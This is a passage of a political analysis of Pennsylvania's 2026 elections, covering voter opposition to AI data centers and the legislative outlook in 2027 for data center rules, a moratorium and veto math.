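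In a survey of likely Pennsylvania voters from 17 to 21 August, six in ten opposed building data centers for AI in the United States, including eight in ten of the youngest voters, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). The Quinnipiac polls had asked about a data center in the respondent's own community, and people often oppose locally what they would accept elsewhere. The August result suggests that most opponents did not simply want the projects moved to another town.

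Voters who dislike data centers may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Borick doubted that the issue would bring many people to the polls or decide the votes of people who lived far from a project. He expected it to matter mainly in close races near proposed sites.

The governor's race is the best evidence that data centers did not drive the statewide result. Garrity demanded a pause, while Shapiro had promoted the industry for more than a year and offered only conditions on it. If data centers had been most voters' main concern, her position should have helped her, but she lost badly. Shapiro's August order may have reduced the number of votes he lost over the issue, and some voters probably did not trust Garrity's change of position.

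Democrats also won control of Congress on the same day, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How Democrats flipped the Pa. Senate and Congress to take control* (2026) reported. A national swing like that, with a popular governor at the top of the ticket, could have defeated several Republican state senators even if data centers had not been an issue. At least one vulnerable Republican, Camera Bartolotta, kept her seat after a hard race, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Democrats win enough seats to gain full control in Harrisburg* (2026).

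Brown's defeat is hard to interpret because she and Wrightson both supported a halt. Voters may have found his position more convincing, blamed her party for the stalled bills, or simply wanted a Democrat. Comparing Brown's share of the vote with other Republicans' share in the same precincts could help separate these explanations, but no such comparison has surfaced. If she did worse than Garrity near Archbald but not elsewhere in the district, data centers would be a likely reason.

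Data centers probably helped Democrats in the northeast, but they are a poor explanation for the whole election. They could still have affected who controls the Senate, because the chamber would have been tied 25–25 if Brown had kept her seat.

### Plans for 2027

Democratic leaders celebrated on the capitol steps the day after the election. Jay Costa, who is expected to become the Senate's president pro tempore, said Republicans there had failed to act on more than 200 House bills. He promised to get long-delayed bills to the governor's desk. The Express reported that the top priorities were a $15 minimum wage and access to reproductive health care. A longer list included "guardrails around data centers," home health workers' pay, public education and paid family leave.

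Shapiro said he had a mandate and named five things Democrats would do quickly: raise the minimum wage, fund mass transit, increase housing, protect reproductive freedom and help victims of child sexual abuse sue. Data centers weren't on the list. WHYY's *Shapiro outlines Pa. policy plans after Democrats take control in Harrisburg* (2026) added legal marijuana as a possibility for 2027.

The governor may have felt less urgency about legislation because his August order was already in force. But he still has good reason to want it, because a new version of House Bill 2650 would give the order's limits on the sales tax exemption a firmer legal basis, and a later governor could not repeal the law alone.

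New members may push harder for data center regulation. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) reports that Democrats who flipped seats said they would make it a priority in 2027. Before the election, *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* (Seal, 2026) suggested that Shapiro, rather than the Senate, could become "the limiting factor" on environmental legislation.

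#### The votes for rules and for a halt

A bill needs 26 votes in the Senate, exactly the number Democrats will have, so a single Democratic senator could block any bill that no Republican supports. In the House, where a bill needs 102 votes, Democrats could lose at least nine of their own members' votes and still pass it.

Local pauses have the best chance of passing, since both parties supported them in 2026. The cost bill will be harder to pass. Every House Democrat voted for it in March, and the building trades unions supported it, but Senate Democrats have never had to vote on it. Industry groups that once relied on Pittman will concentrate on the few Democrats most worried about jobs.

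A statewide halt has much less support. Wrightson is the clearest advocate among the incoming members, and told the Altoona Mirror he would prefer never to see a data center in Pennsylvania. But he is replacing Brown, who also backed a moratorium, so his victory adds no vote for one. Brown's departure also removes the only Republican cosponsor on Muth's printed bill.

Muth has no known plan for a 2027 version of the moratorium. Neither Shapiro nor the legislative leaders called for a halt in their remarks after the election, and the word "guardrails" suggests they intend to let construction continue under rules. At least one Democratic senator, Patty Kim, has also objected to the length of Muth's moratorium.

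Even if both chambers passed a moratorium, Shapiro could veto it, though he has not said he would. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 34 senators and 136 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need eight Republican senators and more than 20 Republican representatives.

Delay also reduces the number of projects a moratorium could stop. If legislators passed the terms of Muth's 2026 bill in mid-2027, any campus that had all its permits by then would have a much stronger claim to go ahead.
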